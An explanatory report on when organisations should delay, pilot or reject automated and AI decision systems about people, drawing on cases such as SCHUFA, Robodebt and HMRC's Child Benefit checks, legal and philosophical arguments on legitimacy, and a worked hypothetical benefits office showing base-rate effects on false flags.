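# When an organisation should delay or reject AI for decisions about people

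## What does it mean to withhold AI from a decision?

An organisation withholds AI from a decision when it could let an AI system make or shape that decision but chooses not to, temporarily or permanently. This report concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and who sees a doctor first. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, whether it built the system or bought it. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from patterns in past cases. But much simpler software can raise the same difficulties. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers automated decision-making (ADM) that involves no AI.

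Deployers have good reasons to want such systems. The ICO lists faster and more consistent decisions, and criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. It also warns that an error, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect many people.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is one about a person or case that a computer system makes, or largely settles, without a human weighing it. Between 2018 and 2022, for example, Uber's software deactivated some drivers' accounts when it registered suspected fraud or poor customer reviews. The deactivation was temporary at first but became permanent if the poor reviews persisted, and drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority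 imposed the fine after 171 French drivers complained. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

Decision support means using a system's output as advice to a person who is supposed to decide. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a page on UK data protection law, gives the example of an employee who keeps arriving late. The clocking-in system flags the lateness, and a human resources manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning.

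A system does not count as decision support just because a person is involved somewhere in the process. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO reads that phrase strictly, requiring a reviewer who is trained to understand the system's limits, has the authority to change the result, and looks at the relevant data in every case before the decision reaches the person it affects. Spot checks fail this test because the system's output alone decides the unchecked cases. Meaningful human review similarly means review by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome.

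Taking that person out of a procedure can be a small change with large effects. Before 2015, Australian officials compared tax records with welfare records to find possible overpayments, but they treated discrepancies as leads, and staff gathered more evidence on a subset of them, as the law required. In 2015 the government introduced a system that sent the claimant a letter based on the discrepancy and raised a debt against anyone who failed to reply. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that this led to widespread errors, because the method assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, and that the government eventually agreed to repay more than 750 million Australian dollars.

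It is hardest to tell whether AI has been withheld from a decision when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this situation in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held, it told her the score and the broad method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was already a decision in law, because the score played a "determining role": banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Under a narrower reading, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally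 did not know how the agency had reached the score.

The court's reasoning relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal affairs site, noted. If banks often departed from the score for reasons of their own, it would be much closer to decision support. A deployer can therefore learn something about its own system by counting how often staff depart from the output. A low count is ambiguous, because staff may agree with a good system for good reasons, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

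Estimates of how common automated decisions are depend on what a survey counts. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, reported that 46% of organisations used AI for "decision optimization" and that 22% had a fully automated deployment, one that runs with little or no routine human involvement. Those figures cover all kinds of business decisions, including stock orders and expense claims. Automated decisions about people appear to be much rarer. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decisions, though 10% of large ones did. Many organisations instead describe their systems as decision support, and the ICO infers that people remain involved to some degree. The SCHUFA case is a reason to treat that inference with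 caution, because a score can determine the outcome even when a bank employee signs the letter.

### An invented benefits office

In this hypothetical example, a benefits office handles 120,000 claims a year, of which 2% are irregular, meaning that the claimant is not entitled to some or all of the money. The office is considering a system that would suspend payment on any claim it flags. The system would flag 80% of the irregular claims and 5% of the sound ones.

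| | Flagged, payment suspended | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 1,920 | 480 | 2,400 |
| Sound claims | 5,880 | 111,720 | 117,600 |
| All claims | 7,800 | 112,200 | 120,000 |

A false flag is a sound claim that the system marks as suspect. The office would have 5,880 of them a year, so about three in four suspensions would fall on people whose claims are sound. The share is this high, even though the system catches 80% of irregular claims and wrongly flags only 5% of sound ones, because sound claims outnumber irregular ones by 49 to 1.

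The suspension would be an automated decision even if an officer opened every flagged file the following week, because by then the claimant would already have gone without the money.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has run something close to this. It used Home Office travel records to look for families still claiming Child Benefit after leaving the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending watchdog, covers 23,794 enquiries that HMRC opened between August and October 2025. HMRC estimated fraud and error at 2.0% of Child Benefit spending, whereas the invented office's 2% is a share of claims. At first HMRC suspended payments immediately and without notifying people, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the suspended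 claims as eligible, according to the NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The rest were not all proven fraud. At an earlier count, HMRC had 5,600 enquiries open in which the claimant had not responded.

HMRC estimated the scheme's return on investment at 14:1, well above the 3:1 minimum the government usually expects from such work. A scheme can evidently achieve that return and still suspend more eligible families than ineligible ones.

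### Going ahead, piloting, delaying, rejecting

The invented office can respond to its proposed system in four ways. It can put the system into ordinary use on all 120,000 claims. Or it can run a limited pilot, which means using the system on a bounded set of cases for a fixed period to answer a stated question, with no commitment to continue. The office might pick 2,000 claims and send the flags to an officer while payments continue, so that nobody loses income because of the pilot. If the promised rates hold, the officer will see about 130 flags, 98 of them false.

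An organisation delays AI when it refuses to use it for now, names a defect to fix, and sets a test that will show whether the defect has been fixed. For example, an office might say, "We will not suspend payments until claimants have a month to reply, and until a trial shows that our letters reach them." Saying "The system needs more work" is too vague to count as a delay, because nobody could tell when the work was finished.

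An organisation rejects AI when it refuses to use it and does not expect more testing or engineering to change that decision. One possible reason is Roy's argument that a decision affecting someone's rights, livelihood or health requires human judgement and so cannot be fully automated. An office that took this view would reject automatic suspension whether the false-flag rate was 5% or 0.5%, but it might still pilot the same software as decision support. Each of the four responses applies to a particular use of a system, so an office can reject one use while it tries out another.

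HMRC passed through three of the four. According to the NAO, it ran a pilot in 2024, began the first full rollout in August 2025, paused new enquiries, and began a second rollout in March 2026 with changes prompted by problems in the first. The pilot was a poor guide to the first rollout because the procedure had changed. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that in 2024 HMRC had checked the travel data against parents' payroll tax records. Such records matter because a parent who is working and paying tax in the UK has probably not emigrated. The first rollout went ahead without that early check.

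Abandonment is a broader term than rejection. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines it as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, at any point before or after deployment, and treats it as neither good nor bad in itself. A team may abandon a harmful system, or a useful one because the money ran out. Only some abandonments involve a judgement that the system should not make the decision.

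### Faults in the model and faults in the organisation

The 5,880 false flags are the model's errors, but suspending payment before asking the claimant any questions is the organisation's fault, and a better model would not fix it. If engineers halved the false-flag rate to 2.5%, the office would still cut off payments without warning to 2,940 people with sound claims. If the office instead kept the same model but responded to each flag with a letter and a month's grace, there would be just as many errors, but most of the people wrongly flagged would only have to reply to a letter.

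HMRC's Child Benefit checks had problems with both data and procedure. Some reports suggested that the travel data missed the return journeys of people from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through the Republic of Ireland. Any system built on those records would have the same fault. The procedural problems were that HMRC had dropped the payroll check and suspended payments before hearing from claimants, and it fixed these by changing the procedure. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC brought the payroll check back and gave claimants at least a month to show that they were entitled.

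Caetano and colleagues call it a control gap when managers cannot get their real intentions into the system, for instance because experienced staff used common sense and never needed those intentions spelled out. They call it a monitoring gap when managers cannot see what the system is doing to people. HMRC had a monitoring gap. It measured compliance outcomes, but could not answer when the NAO asked how long, on average, wrongly suspended families had waited for their money.

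The distinction matters most when an organisation delays using AI, because it has to identify the right defect to fix. If the problem is an office's own suspension rule, retraining the software will improve the software's next test score, but the office will still receive much the same complaints.

### Legal bans and no-go conditions

A legal ban applies whether or not the deployer agrees with it. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, for example. In principle, EU data protection law also prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects. The CJEU lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The UK now generally permits such decisions with safeguards, under tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The invented office's automatic suspension would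 probably need a specific legal basis in an EU country, while in the UK the main legal question would be whether the safeguards were in place.

A no-go condition is a stated requirement that stops a deployment if it isn't met, whatever the system's other merits. An organisation can set its own where the law allows the deployment or doesn't address it. Roy mentions companies whose own privacy and security rules make automating a decision a "no-go". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises organisations to stop deploying a system whose risks exceed their own maximum tolerance, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis by the American privacy group EPIC. The weakness of a self-imposed condition is that whoever wrote it can usually lift it by granting a waiver, a recorded permission to deploy without a required safeguard.

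Unlike an ordinary criterion, a no-go condition cannot be offset by a system's other strengths. A weighted scorecard could let a high enough catch rate make up for having no way to repay people, but a no-go condition would not. Five conditions are candidates for this treatment, and for the benefits office they would be as follows.

- Explanation: the office can tell each claimant why the system flagged the claim, in enough detail for the claimant to dispute it.
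- Data security: the office can protect the personal data that the system uses against theft, leaks and use for other purposes.
- Human review: a person with the time, information, skill and authority to overrule the flag examines it before the claimant loses any money.
- Correction of harm: the office can find its wrong decisions, reverse them and make good the losses they caused.
- Audit: the office keeps an audit trail, that is, records from which an outsider can reconstruct how it reached a particular decision.

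## Why should an organisation have to justify automation, and not only show that it works?

HMRC's Child Benefit checks worked if judged by return on investment, but not if judged by accuracy. Any claim that a system works depends on what someone chose to measure, and the people the system is used to judge seldom have a say in that choice. Several writers on law, philosophy and computer science conclude that an organisation owes those people more than a good test result.

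1. A decision about someone's money, job, liberty or care exercises power over that person.
2. The person usually cannot avoid the decision by going elsewhere.
3. Automation changes who makes the decision, how many people a mistake reaches, or what a person can do about a mistake.
4. Whoever brings about such a change owes the people it affects reasons for it, and technical success is not a sufficient reason.

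### Power, and the chance to go elsewhere

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. A benefits office has this power, and so does a travel agency that uses software to choose who sees a holiday offer. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the travel agency example and finds the system fairly unobjectionable because the stakes are so low. A requirement to justify power therefore needs a threshold of seriousness, and nobody has said exactly where it lies.

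The definition also covers parties other than the deployer. Northpointe, a private company, built COMPAS, software that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The company's engineers chose what the software would predict and what information it would use, so they had some power over people they would never meet. Wang and colleagues add that government agencies often do not realise they are delegating policy when they buy such a system.

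People can be unable to opt out of an automated decision. A defendant can't choose another court, a borrower may find that every lender uses some kind of scoring, and a school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poorer and marginalised people have fewer alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they never agreed to. Telling people about the system does not help much if they can't act on the information. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) observe in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that nobody with a job and a family can check which of thousands of companies hold correct information about them and use it fairly.

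People can opt out of some decisions more easily than others. They usually cannot opt out in welfare and criminal justice. In hiring, an applicant can normally try other employers with other criteria, but has less choice if those employers all buy the same product. People can opt out of many consumer services, and their consent may be enough to justify automation there.

### What changes when software takes over

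Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power the law has already made legitimate needs no new justification. An employer already has the power to hire, for example, and might see software as only a new way of using it. Many organisations that screen job applicants, price insurance or set loan terms may therefore have nothing new to justify. Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with new relations of power, which arise when an outside party gains influence over a decision or when the existing decision-maker's power changes. COMPAS did both by giving Northpointe a part in decisions that had belonged to the state and letting judges rely on scores whose workings were obscure.

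The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI raises no new question of legitimacy when it enters a system that was already coercive, or when it does not make coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the amount of coercion is irrelevant because the relation between the parties has changed. That seems right for COMPAS, but it leaves open how large a change must be to require justification. A new case-management program also brings an outside supplier into a benefits office, and hardly anyone would demand a public justification for it.

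An organisation can settle this by comparing the procedure before and after automation. Wang and colleagues distinguish software that applies a rule officials have already written from machine learning, in which the software derives the rule. If the rule was already written, someone has made the policy and can answer for it. With machine learning, the choice of what to predict becomes the policy, often without anyone debating it as one. An organisation that only automates a written rule therefore has less to explain about who decides.

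An organisation may also have to explain how automation affects scale and recourse. The Australian debt system used the same records as before, but it shifted the work of proof from staff to claimants. People can also lose recourse without knowing it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Wang and colleagues report that a glitch gave some families the wrong risk score, and the families could not correct the error because they did not know about it.

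### Why technical success can mislead

A developer may have good accuracy figures for a system that changes the decision in one of these ways. Wang and colleagues give the most detailed case for doubting that such figures are enough to justify using it. They examine what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and using that prediction to make a decision about them. Developers generally sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. They then checked each for seven shortcomings that arise in the ordinary steps of building such a system. The table lists the seven with examples, mostly from the paper.

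| Shortcoming | How it arises |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may look likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra support will not change that. |
| The system predicts a stand-in for the real goal | ImpactPro, which selects patients for a high-risk health programme, predicts healthcare costs. People with poor access to care can have low costs and great needs. |
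| The training cases differ from the cases in use | In some places that use one pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detain too many people. |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts that no record foreshadows. |
| Groups get different error rates | If irregular claims are commoner in one town than another, equally reliable flags will hit more of that town's sound claims. |
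| Proper appeals use up the savings | People need an explanation, access to their data and staff to review the case, and all of these cost money. |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. People with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect the kidneys they had. |

The point about error rates follows from arithmetic. Suppose the invented benefits office serves two towns with 10,000 claims each, of which 2% are irregular in one town and 4% in the other. The system catches 80% of irregular claims in both towns, and its flags are equally reliable, with about one in four flagged claims irregular in each. In the first town it flags 160 irregular claims and 490 sound ones. In the second it flags 320 irregular claims and 980 sound ones. The system therefore wrongly flags 5% of sound claims in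 the first town and about 10% in the second. The office can equalise those two rates, but only by making a flag less reliable in one town or by catching a different share of its irregular claims. Unless the system makes no mistakes, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, and that can't be decided from an accuracy figure.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every shortcoming in each of the eight systems, or 56 pairings in all. They mark the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of these, meaning that it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which outsiders have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22 pairings with concrete evidence. The researchers attribute the gaps to secrecy and a lack of published research, and say that a partial mark doesn't mean the evidence is weak. Secrecy is a good reason to demand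 more from a developer, but it doesn't show how serious a flaw is in a particular product. Seriousness matters because almost every way of making decisions has some of these flaws. For example, a human loan officer can't observe creditworthiness directly either.

Wang and colleagues infer from the recurrence of the flaws that the next system will probably have them too. They therefore want people to treat any such system as illegitimate by default until its developer justifies how it avoids them, and they supply 27 questions for the developer to answer. In the abstract of the later journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) state the thesis differently, writing that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". The eight cases support this wording better because they can show that systems fall short of what their developers promise. Who should have to prove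 what is a separate question that depends on the claims about power and recourse.

The argument also has to rest on those claims when a system falls outside the definition of predictive optimisation. Neither the invented office nor HMRC was predicting the future, because whether a claim is irregular is a fact about the present. Wang and colleagues' evidence did not cover such systems, though they do not call them legitimate.

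### A burden of proof before use

The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish a justification from an explanation. An explanation helps someone understand why a decision came out as it did, while a justification tries to show that the decision was right by some outside standard. A justification therefore needs both a norm and proof that the decision meets it. SCHUFA could have disclosed every factor in its credit score, and the weight of each, without showing that it should use those factors.

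In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale wrote that policymakers tend to presume a firm's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They proposed reversing this presumption, under the name "unlawfulness by default". A firm would first have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Their 2023 paper turns this into a licensing scheme for high-risk AI, with norms from EU data protection law. One norm is that an organisation should use only the data it needs for its stated purpose. For example, an employer that says its software picks the best candidate could not justify collecting candidates' marital status.

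A licence would cover a particular use of a system, so the same technical result could be lawful in one organisation and unlawful in another. Researchers found that people who searched for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, too slight for a human to notice. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a healthcare provider infer the disease from these tremors to offer early diagnosis, but would forbid a firm from doing so to discriminate against people with the disease, even though the inference is equally accurate in both cases.

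Malgieri and Pasquale want the check done before a system is used, partly because companies can treat small fines as a business expense, and partly because people come to depend on a system once they have it. They report that many users suffered emotional distress after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023. They think the authority was right to act, but by then it could only choose between two harms. An earlier check would have spared users that distress. But checking before use can also deny people a system that would have helped them, and this loss is harder to see because they never find out what they missed.

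The scheme would need regulators with far more money and expertise than most have. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable yet and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies.

An organisation can adopt the same order of work without waiting for a law. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit, based on feminist and other social-justice ethics, for companies that build high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. A team using it has to show that an AI system is more effective and desirable than the alternatives, as well as feasible. The team first defines the problem and considers whether inequality shaped it. It then describes what AI would contribute, records how well the best existing practices perform, including those that use no technology, and explains how its system addresses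 the criticisms and past failures of similar systems. The team defines the system's intended use only after completing these steps.

The order matters because a team that starts with the statement of intended use required by the Act has already assumed that there will be a system. The toolkit also offers "exit doors", real examples of companies that decided against AI, such as one that declined to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The toolkit's obvious weakness is that a team that wants to build something also judges whether it should. Hollanek and colleagues explain the design but leave the results of user testing to later papers, so we don't yet know whether the exercise stops projects that would otherwise have gone ahead.

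### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt think that much of this debate starts with the wrong question. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency describe how someone uses power, while legitimacy is about whether they should have it. They give the example of a friend who is bad with money: you might invest the friend's savings more wisely and with perfect care, but that does not entitle you to take control of them. They direct this criticism at Wang and colleagues, among others, though they acknowledge that those researchers call the three qualities necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy. If the criticism is right, a vendor that fixed all seven shortcomings would still have to say who gave it a part in the decision.

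Public acceptance does not show that automation is justified either. Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. In favour of justification, Malgieri and Pasquale report empirical research which found that showing the fairness of an algorithm's goals and reasoning changes users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation do. But a bad justification could presumably do the same if it were persuasive.

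Stone and Mittelstadt test whether three theories from political philosophy, developed mainly for the state, could confer the missing authority. The first is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. Many people will never understand a complex system well enough to give informed consent, and those without alternatives cannot consent voluntarily, so consent suits only low-stakes uses. The second is public reason, an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, which requires those in power to justify society's basic rules in terms that no reasonable person would reject. It gives little guidance on how many false flags an office should accept to catch one more irregular claim, because reasonable people disagree about that.

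They have more hope for democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the rules. Citizens would not need to vote on technical details, because legislatures could authorise automated decisions in the same way that they already let insurers set individual premiums within legal limits. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, so the authority they confer is a matter of degree.

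Stone and Mittelstadt hold that different kinds of power need different kinds of authorisation, so an organisation has no simple test to apply. But a statute that permits automatic suspension of benefits, and sets limits on it, would be better evidence that an organisation is entitled to automate than a high catch rate. A general power to check claims is weaker evidence if the legislature that granted it expected officers to check claims and send letters. Authority is not the only consideration. Stone and Mittelstadt note that apartheid South Africa was an illegitimate regime but was still right to enforce its law against murder.

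### Old procedures and the cost of refusal

Most caseworkers, managers and judges inherited their procedures and were never asked to justify them in this way. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and say that traditional rule-writing is vague about its goals, tends to use crude categories and is open to lobbying. Legal authority, the usual defence of officials, entitles them to decide but doesn't show that they decide well. If power always needs reasons, as the argument assumes, then the old procedures need them too. This objection shows that the burden of justification should not fall on AI alone, but it does not excuse AI from that burden. An office that has never measured its officers' errors also has no right to treat human decisions as the safe option.

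Requiring justification for new systems also protects existing procedures. Malgieri and Pasquale consider a scheme in which older AI applications would count as licensed and only new ones would have to apply. That would be easier to run, but a poor system from ten years ago could stay in use while a better replacement waited for approval. A fixed review date for existing procedures, including human ones, would reduce this advantage.

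The strongest objection is that rejecting automation also hurts people. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predictions of death in the year after surgery to allocate hip and knee replacements among older Americans. By their estimate, moving operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk ones would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. Wang and colleagues treat this as a warning, because nearly four in five of the patients moved down the list would be moved by mistake. But the operations would go to other patients who could benefit. If a hospital system rejects the proposal, those patients wait instead, and no error rate includes them.

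Wang and colleagues have other objections to the surgery proposal, including that it ignores what individual patients want, and these may well be decisive. In their general argument, they accept that a flawed decision system may be legitimate if every available alternative, including shutting it down, would either keep the flaws or cause other serious harm.

### How heavy the burden should be

Whether the burden should be symmetrical depends on which burden one means. The duty to give reasons should apply equally to an organisation that automates a decision and one that declines to, because both are choosing how to treat people. It is less obvious what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive, and simple decision theory helps here. Let *p* be the probability that the automated procedure is better than the existing one. Let *A* be the loss from adopting it if it is in fact worse, and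 *R* the loss from refusing it if it is in fact better. Adopting has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly adopting the system would do as much harm as wrongly refusing it, the organisation should adopt it once it is more likely than not to be better. If wrongly adopting it would do three times as much harm, the organisation should first be more than 75% confident that the system is better.

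There are often good reasons to think that wrongly adopting an AI system would do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A faulty system can affect everyone at once, people come to depend on it, and those it harms may not know that there is a decision they could appeal. A separate reason for making the deployer and its vendor produce the evidence is that they hold it. Sometimes, though, rejection may do more harm, as when a clinic's scans wait weeks for a specialist and it refuses a tool that would sort the urgent ones, particularly if the specialist would still read every scan.

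Under the formula, the required confidence rises with the stakes only if the harm of wrongly adopting the system grows faster than the harm of wrongly refusing it. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. This complicates the common view that the burden should rise with the stakes, although higher stakes do justify more effort to find out whether the system is better. The formula also leaves out whether the organisation is entitled to make the decision, and being 75% confident that the system is better does not give it that authority.

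Most proposals vary how much justification they require, on several grounds at once. Wang and colleagues ask more of governments than of private firms. They also ask more where people have little choice, where the consequences are severe, and where the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. They admit that these distinctions are not always clear. For example, an office could call a suspended benefit either a burden or the loss of an opportunity. The EU's AI Act sorts uses into four tiers, which Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, lists as prohibited, tightly regulated, subject to transparency duties, and largely unregulated. Company size is a poorer guide. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest lighter duties for small firms, but warn that a start-up that scores students can do serious harm.

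The benefits office needs only a modest justification for sending flags to an officer while payments continue, because a wrong flag takes some staff time and perhaps a letter, and the office can stop the next day. It needs a much stronger justification for suspending payments. If it wrongly adopted suspensions, the harm would include unpaid rent for thousands of people with sound claims, whereas if it refused them, it would lose only the irregular payments it could not find in a gentler way.

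## How can an organisation show that automation beats the alternatives?

An organisation that claims an automated procedure is better has to say what it is better than. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare ministry, uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample of requests. Random selection is an easy standard to beat, and nobody proposes it as a way to fight fraud. The comparison also doesn't show the actual rates. If 2% of a random sample were fraudulent, a model three times as effective would still flag requests of which only 6% were fraudulent.

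Before it used the model, DWP required every claimant to attend an appointment where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. The record describes the new approach as more efficient but gives no figures comparing the two. Its "alternatives considered" section lists none, giving the reason that DWP's other fraud controls complement the model. It is also unclear whether the model pays for itself. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* put the model's direct returns at no more than about £1.6 million a year, and DWP did not clarify whether that exceeded what it had spent.

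### Four comparisons

The most obvious comparison is with the present process, measured as it actually runs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. This is usually a mixture of priority categories, institutional policy and staff discretion.

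Hiring more staff for the present process is a separate option, because the money spent on a system could pay for people instead. Liu and colleagues count the whole cost of owning a system, including the staff who develop and maintain it. A simple rule, such as checking every claim where the reported rent has risen by a third, may find most of what a complex model would. Doing nothing is also an option to compare, since some checks cost more than they recover.

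In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that flagged welfare applications for investigation, and compared it with the existing process. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city would use the pilot to determine whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applications, but the evaluators could not tell whether it discriminated. The city later abandoned the project, according to the newspaper Trouw, so outperforming the existing process was evidently not enough.

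### Does the system predict the right thing?

Any of these comparisons can mislead if the test measures the wrong outcome. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences. A predictive system is valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts, with acceptable accuracy in real use as well as in development. The paper puts validity before fairness because it is hard to tell whether a system treats people fairly without knowing what it measures.

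Designers often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but the records only show whom the police arrested again. If the police arrest one racial group more often than another for crimes that both commit at similar rates, a model that predicts arrests well can still be bad at predicting crime.

Testing can miss such a fault if it relies on the same measure as the algorithm. ImpactPro predicts patients' healthcare costs in place of their needs, and Liu and colleagues recount that an initial evaluation of one widely used algorithm also used costs as its measure. That evaluation found the scores about equally reliable for Black and white patients. Researchers found that the algorithm understated the needs of Black patients, who faced barriers to getting care, only when they compared the scores with more direct measures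 of health.

The invented benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose its records count a claim as irregular whenever payment stopped after a check. Some of those claimants were entitled to the money but never answered the letter checking their claim, so the system would partly learn to find people who don't answer letters. A test against the same records would count those people as correctly flagged.

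Even if an organisation has chosen the right outcome to measure, its past data may not show whether automation would do better. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues cite research on consumer lending in which the differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among everyone who applied. Past decisions can also change the outcome. When child welfare staff investigate a family, they may arrange services that prevent harm, and the records then show a good outcome. A system that learned from those records without accounting for the investigation could rate similar families as low-risk and advise against investigating them.

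Many statistical corrections assume that the organisation has recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The benefits office could more simply check a random sample of claims thoroughly. DWP already does something like this to estimate fraud and error, sampling five or six benefits each year, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The sample has to be large when irregular claims are rare. Among 5,000 random claims, the office would expect about 100 irregular ones. If the system caught 80 of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%.

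DWP compares the model's selections with a random control group. Staff receive a mixture of randomly chosen requests and requests that the model rated as high-risk, without being told which are which, so the model's rating can't sway them. The comparison still depends on staff decisions, which are a proxy for whether the requests were fraudulent.

Coston and colleagues suggest that a team first write down what it would ask an oracle who knew the future, then compare that with what its data contain. They only sketch the procedure, and they say that validity alone does not justify using a system.

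### Counting the errors

Suppose the invented office has done this work and the promised rates are real. Then 1,920 of its 7,800 flags, or about 25%, are right. Checking 7,800 claims at random would find only about 156 irregular ones. The office could therefore truthfully advertise its system as about 12 times as good as chance, even though about three in four of its flags are wrong.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but an office that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

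The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all claims that are irregular. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of irregular claims caught and *f* the share of sound claims wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table keeps the catch rate at 80% and the false-flag rate at 5%, and changes only the base rate among the 120,000 claims.

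| Base rate | Irregular claims caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 480 | 5,970 | 7% |
| 1% | 960 | 5,940 | 14% |
| 2% | 1,920 | 5,880 | 25% |
| 5% | 4,800 | 5,700 | 46% |
| 10% | 9,600 | 5,400 | 64% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when the base rate is above about 5.9%. A vendor that tested the same system on a file in which half the claims were irregular could report that 94% of the flags were right. An office should therefore ask what the base rate was in any test it relies on.

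Base rates also change. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year. Those figures are shares of spending, but if the share of irregular claims fell by the same amount, the proportion of the invented system's flags that were wrong would rise from 31% to 37%, even with no change to the software.

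The office still has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose finding an irregular claim saves £1,200, and checking any claim by letter, while payments continue, costs £30 in staff time and trouble for the claimant. The system costs £300,000 a year to run. These figures are invented, as are the results for the other options in the next table.

| Option | Claims checked | Irregular claims found | Savings minus costs |
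|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Present process | 7,800 | 1,200 | £1,206,000 |
| Present process with more staff | 11,700 | 1,600 | £1,569,000 |
| Simple rule | 7,800 | 1,700 | £1,806,000 |
| AI system | 7,800 | 1,920 | £1,770,000 |

The system easily beats the present process, but the simple rule does slightly better, and slightly different numbers would reverse that order. The more important figure is the system's contribution over the rule, which is 220 irregular claims worth £264,000. The office should not pay more than that for the system each year. A business case that credited the system with all 1,920 claims would overstate its value almost ninefold.

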